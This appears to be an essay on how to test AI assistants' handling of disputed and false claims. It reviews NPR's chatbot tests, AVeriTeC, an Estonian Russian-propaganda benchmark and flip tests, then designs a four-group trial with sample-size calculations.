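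Google and DuckDuckGo both objected that replies marked as failures had given readers useful context and links. They have a point, because NPR was more generous to ordinary search results, which needed only one relevant link that didn't uncritically repeat the false story. Even a page of general background could count as relevant. If a chatbot listed the same links and accurately described who published each, NPR would not count the reply as a debunk. (Its direct comparison of chatbots with search engines was more lenient.)

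Meta AI's reply about Le Point expressed no doubt until the sixth paragraph, which shows why NPR was strict. The reply did little harm if most people read that far, but a lot if they stopped after the first line. Google and NPR disagree about what readers do with such an answer, and neither has published a measurement of that. DuckDuckGo asks users to flag bad answers, but people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to flag it.

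A test that counts sources has a different bias. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a study by NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, which asked four AI applications 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 election in three languages. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. These figures are a useful warning about what Russian speakers see. But scoring assistants by this share would give a perfect score to a one-word verdict with no links, and would penalise an answer that cites Russia's Defence Ministry to show where a rumour began as much as one that cites the ministry as proof.

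### Claims with four possible labels

AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a standard set of test claims for automated fact-checkers, gives credit for recognising that the evidence is inadequate. It contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, each labelled "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

For each claim, a paid worker wrote questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool meant to show only pages published before the claim. A second worker saw only those questions and answers and chose a label. If the two workers' labels differed, new workers started again, and the researchers dropped the claim if the labels still didn't match. The second worker was in effect using a provenance-only answer, so designers of such answers could test them the same way, by checking whether someone who sees only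 the evidence reaches the right conclusion.

When the researchers had 100 claims labelled a second time, the agreement score was 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four possible labels, this means the two sets matched about 71% of the time.

The set has several weaknesses as a test of either design. One is that 61% of the 500 claims developers use for practice are refuted, because fact-checkers mostly pick false claims. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, working without evidence, labelled 53.2% of the 500 correctly, while answering "refuted" every time would have scored 61%. The best system in its comparison scored 75.2%.

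The fourth label also combines two problems. Sources may conflict because investigators disagree, or a claim may be technically true but leave out something important. A reader needs to see both sides in the first case and the missing fact in the second. The early models that Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested rarely got this label right, even when given the workers' own evidence.

Scoring the evidence is harder still. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give credit for a label only if the system's questions and answers resemble the workers' closely enough. They recommend a cutoff of 0.25 on a measure of overlapping wording, but when two people gathered evidence for the same claim, the average overlap was 0.22. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one worker found the country's rank in Africa and another found the litres drunk per person. Either could be a good way to check the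 claim, but an automatic scorer would give them a low overlap score. The scorer also can't check whether an answer matches the page it cites. ChatGPT correctly labelled a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens as supported, but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that didn't exist.

### The Estonian benchmark

The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, a public leaderboard with openly published data, includes a 2026 benchmark on resistance to Russian propaganda. The government-sponsored institute worked with Propastop, a volunteer group that tracks disinformation, to identify 14 Russian narratives and write 75 questions. Some questions were neutral, some contained false assumptions, and some were meant to elicit misinformation. They tested 60 models on these questions in Estonian, English and Russian.

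Published descriptions of a good answer don't quite agree. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) quotes the institute as wanting models to "push back" on Russia's strategic narratives and to avoid "tak[ing] positions" on the topics in them, which may mean taking Russia's positions. Desmarais (2026), in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda*, says the top mark, 5 out of 5, indicates a balanced response. A provenance-only answer about the monastery would take no position and might well be balanced, but it wouldn't push back, so its mark would depend on which description the judge followed.

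The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that a version of Claude Opus 4.5 marked the answers, after calibration and a check by Propastop's experts, and that Claude models took the top places. A model may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. However, models from Nvidia and Alibaba came next, so Claude models weren't the only ones to get high marks.

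The narratives are also of different kinds. One of Desmarais's two examples presents Russia's removal of Ukrainian children from war zones as a legitimate evacuation, and the other accuses NATO of breaking a promise not to expand eastward. Historians still argue about what Western leaders told Moscow in 1990 and whether it amounted to a promise, so a good answer on NATO needs more room for interpretation than one on the children. Since every theme is a Russian narrative, a model that rejected everything Russia said, including the true parts, could score very well.

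The models had no web search, so the benchmark can't measure how well they find or describe sources. According to BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), slanted questions in the benchmark nearly doubled the chance of a propaganda-style answer in some cases, and weaker models' results differed by up to 15% between languages. A test that asked only neutral questions in English would have missed both problems.

### Swapping the sides

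A tester can check for favouritism by changing only which side a claim helps. Forethought calls this a flip test and suggests it as one of several tests for "epistemic virtues", such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery. OpenAI and Anthropic have compared how their models handle political requests from opposing sides, but a flip test for an AI analyst would use factual claims with the same evidence.

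The tester has to invent an incident and write two versions of a file of documents about it, because the countries' roles in a real event can't be swapped. In one version, Russia denies damaging a church and Ukraine displays drone fragments. In the other, the countries change places. A verdict analyst should give nearly the same probability both times. A provenance-only analyst should put the fragments equally high in both answers and mention each time that the investigators belong to one side in the war.

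A difference may reflect one government's worse record of false denials rather than prejudice. Suppose an analyst starts out 80% sure that country A's denial is false and 50% sure that country B's is. The table shows how sure the analyst should be after seeing evidence that is either twice or 50 times as likely if the denial is false as if it is true.

| Strength of the evidence | Country A's denial is false | Country B's denial is false |
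|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| 50 times as likely | 99.5% | 98.0% |

When the evidence is strong, the gap between verdicts should almost disappear. Flip tests are therefore most informative in these cases, because the governments' records can't explain why an analyst still reaches different verdicts.

Forethought also suggests penalising hedges that make an answer's claims unclear, and rewarding varied, extensive results when the user is searching. A provenance-only answer would probably do badly on the first and well on the second, so its overall score would depend on how the tester weighted them. Forethought recommends changing the tests from time to time so that developers can't tune their models to them.

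### Where the right answers come from

Testing what people believe still requires claims whose truth is known. For contested claims, testers have three main sources, each suited to different questions.

The most natural test would be to save what assistants say about the Minab strike today and score it once investigators publish their findings. Researchers should decide beforehand whose findings will count, since the Pentagon is investigating its own forces. Participants would have to see the saved answers, because an assistant that searches the live web a year later may find the inquiry's conclusion. Even AVeriTeC's date filter was imperfect, and about 6% of the answers in its practice set came from fact-checking sites.

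Panels drawn from opposing sides are quicker. Suppose three people from each side label a claim true or false, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each side's majority will be right 89.6% of the time. If researchers keep only the claims on which both majorities agree, they keep about 81%, and nearly 99% of those labels are right. In a real dispute, the two sides tend to make opposite mistakes, so the panels would discard more claims, and those would often be the ones people most want checked. The panels would also miss mistakes that both sides share. They are better suited to questions of wording, such as whether a summary is misleading, than to questions such as who fired a missile.

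Test questions about fabricated sources have the most certain answers. Le Point can say whether it published a video, and researchers who invent a newspaper for an experiment know that it doesn't exist. But a forged source shows only that the attribution is false. The AI-made picture of the burning cathedral showed a real fire, so researchers need separate evidence before they use a claim in a test as a false one.

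### A trial with four groups

A trial could randomly assign people to four groups. The made-up answers below are about the claim that Le Point found more than 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers living illegally in France.

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| No help | The claim |
| Provenance only | "The story spread on pro-Russian Telegram channels from 10 April 2026, some with a video bearing Le Point's logo. Gwara Media found neither the video nor the investigation on the magazine's website." |
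| Verdict only | "Almost certainly false." |
| Both | The verdict, then the provenance |

With these groups, researchers can measure what a verdict adds for people who have the sources and for people who don't. Each person should stay in one group, because seeing a verdict on one claim may change how they read the next source list.

One assistant should produce all the answers in two steps. It would first find and describe sources without judging the claim, then give a verdict based on those sources. If the assistant reached a verdict first, it might choose sources that supported that verdict, which would indirectly convey the verdict to the provenance-only group. Assistants word their answers differently each time, so researchers should save several answers to each claim and show each participant one at random.

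Researchers would assemble 80 claims in 20 sets of four. A set on immigration, for example, would contain one true and one false claim that please the left, and one of each that please the right. Researchers would run a pilot without AI help to check whether the four claims are about equally believable. Each participant would judge five sets, or 20 claims, half of them true. Someone who believes whatever suits their party would get half of them wrong, as would someone who calls everything false.

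Four of each participant's ten false claims would rest on a planted source, such as a forged logo, an invented newspaper, an imitation fact-check or five copies of one report. The assistant would search a closed collection of saved pages, so the forgeries would never reach the open web, and researchers would tell participants at the end which sources were planted. Four of the true claims should come from real but obscure outlets, because otherwise a design that made people distrust every unfamiliar name would look like a success.

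Researchers should leave the assistant's mistakes in the test. The month-long study of chatbot conversations removed them, so it couldn't show what happens when people trust a wrong answer. If the assistant judges about 80% of claims correctly, each participant will get about four claims that it judges incorrectly. If it makes very few errors, researchers can add claims that it gets wrong and give those claims less weight in the averages.

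Participants would judge four claims in each of five weekly sessions. A week after the last session, everyone would judge 20 new claims without help. The no-help group would provide the comparison that the month-long study lacked. Repeating a few old claims in the last test would show whether people remember corrections, which is different from judging new claims well.

### What to measure

Participants would estimate the probability that each claim is true. Their discernment is their average estimate for true claims minus their average for false ones. Someone who averages 70% on true claims and 30% on false ones scores 40 points, while someone who answers 10% every time scores zero. The same estimates would show whether participants' confidence is well calibrated. Paying a bonus based on the Brier score would give them a reason to answer honestly.

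Researchers can't directly measure how often the provenance-only group accepts wrong answers, because that group never sees a verdict. They can instead take the claims that the assistant judged wrongly, whether or not participants saw its verdict, and compare how often each group made the same mistake. The no-help group's error rate on those claims shows how much of the error is due to the claims being hard.

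The software would record how long people spend on each claim and which links they open. People in experiments read more than people on phones do, so participants should be free to answer as soon as they like without losing pay. A second version could show each answer inside a busy feed to test whether the results hold.

Each session could also include one unsettled claim, such as that over-reliance on AI caused the Minab strike. People's probability estimates for it couldn't be scored for accuracy, but if a design left them 95% sure, that would be a fault.

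### How many people it would take

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 75% and 80% of claims judged correctly. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. The number of independent judgements they need in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20] / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

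Twenty judgements by one person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes *m* judgements and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,126 judgements, or 107 people, and the whole trial needs 428 people.

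The correlation matters a great deal, and researchers would have to estimate it in a pilot.

| Correlation between one person's judgements | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55 |
| 0.05 | 107 |
| 0.10 | 159 |
| 0.20 | 262 |

These numbers are for one comparison chosen in advance, such as provenance only against verdict only. Comparing all six pairs of groups, with a standard correction for multiple comparisons, would raise the number per group from 107 to 165. Some people will also drop out during the trial, and if a fifth do, researchers need to recruit 134 per group to finish with 107. They should also check whether more people drop out of the groups with more to read, since those who stay may be unusually patient.

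With 107 people per group, the trial would be less precise on wrong verdicts, because each person would see only about four. It could reliably detect a gap of about 10 points, such as 50% against 60%. That should be enough if the gap is similar to the 19 points between passages and ChatGPT's explanations in the 2023 experiment on Wikipedia claims. A comparison among supporters of one party would use half the participants and could detect a difference of about 7 points in overall accuracy.

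The choice of claims adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out. One design might help a lot with forged videos and hardly at all with misleading statistics. If its advantage varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 15 points, then with 80 claims this variation adds about as much uncertainty as the differences between people do. The chance of detecting a five-point advantage for claims of this kind in general then falls from 80% to about 53%. Doubling both the claims and the participants, to 160 claims and 214 people per group, would raise it to about 82%.

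A much smaller difference would be impractical to detect. In the Wikipedia experiment, people were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's verdict. Confirming a gap that small would take about 3,000 people per group. If the designs turned out to be that close in accuracy, the choice between them would depend on how long each takes and how often each leads people to repeat the assistant's mistakes.
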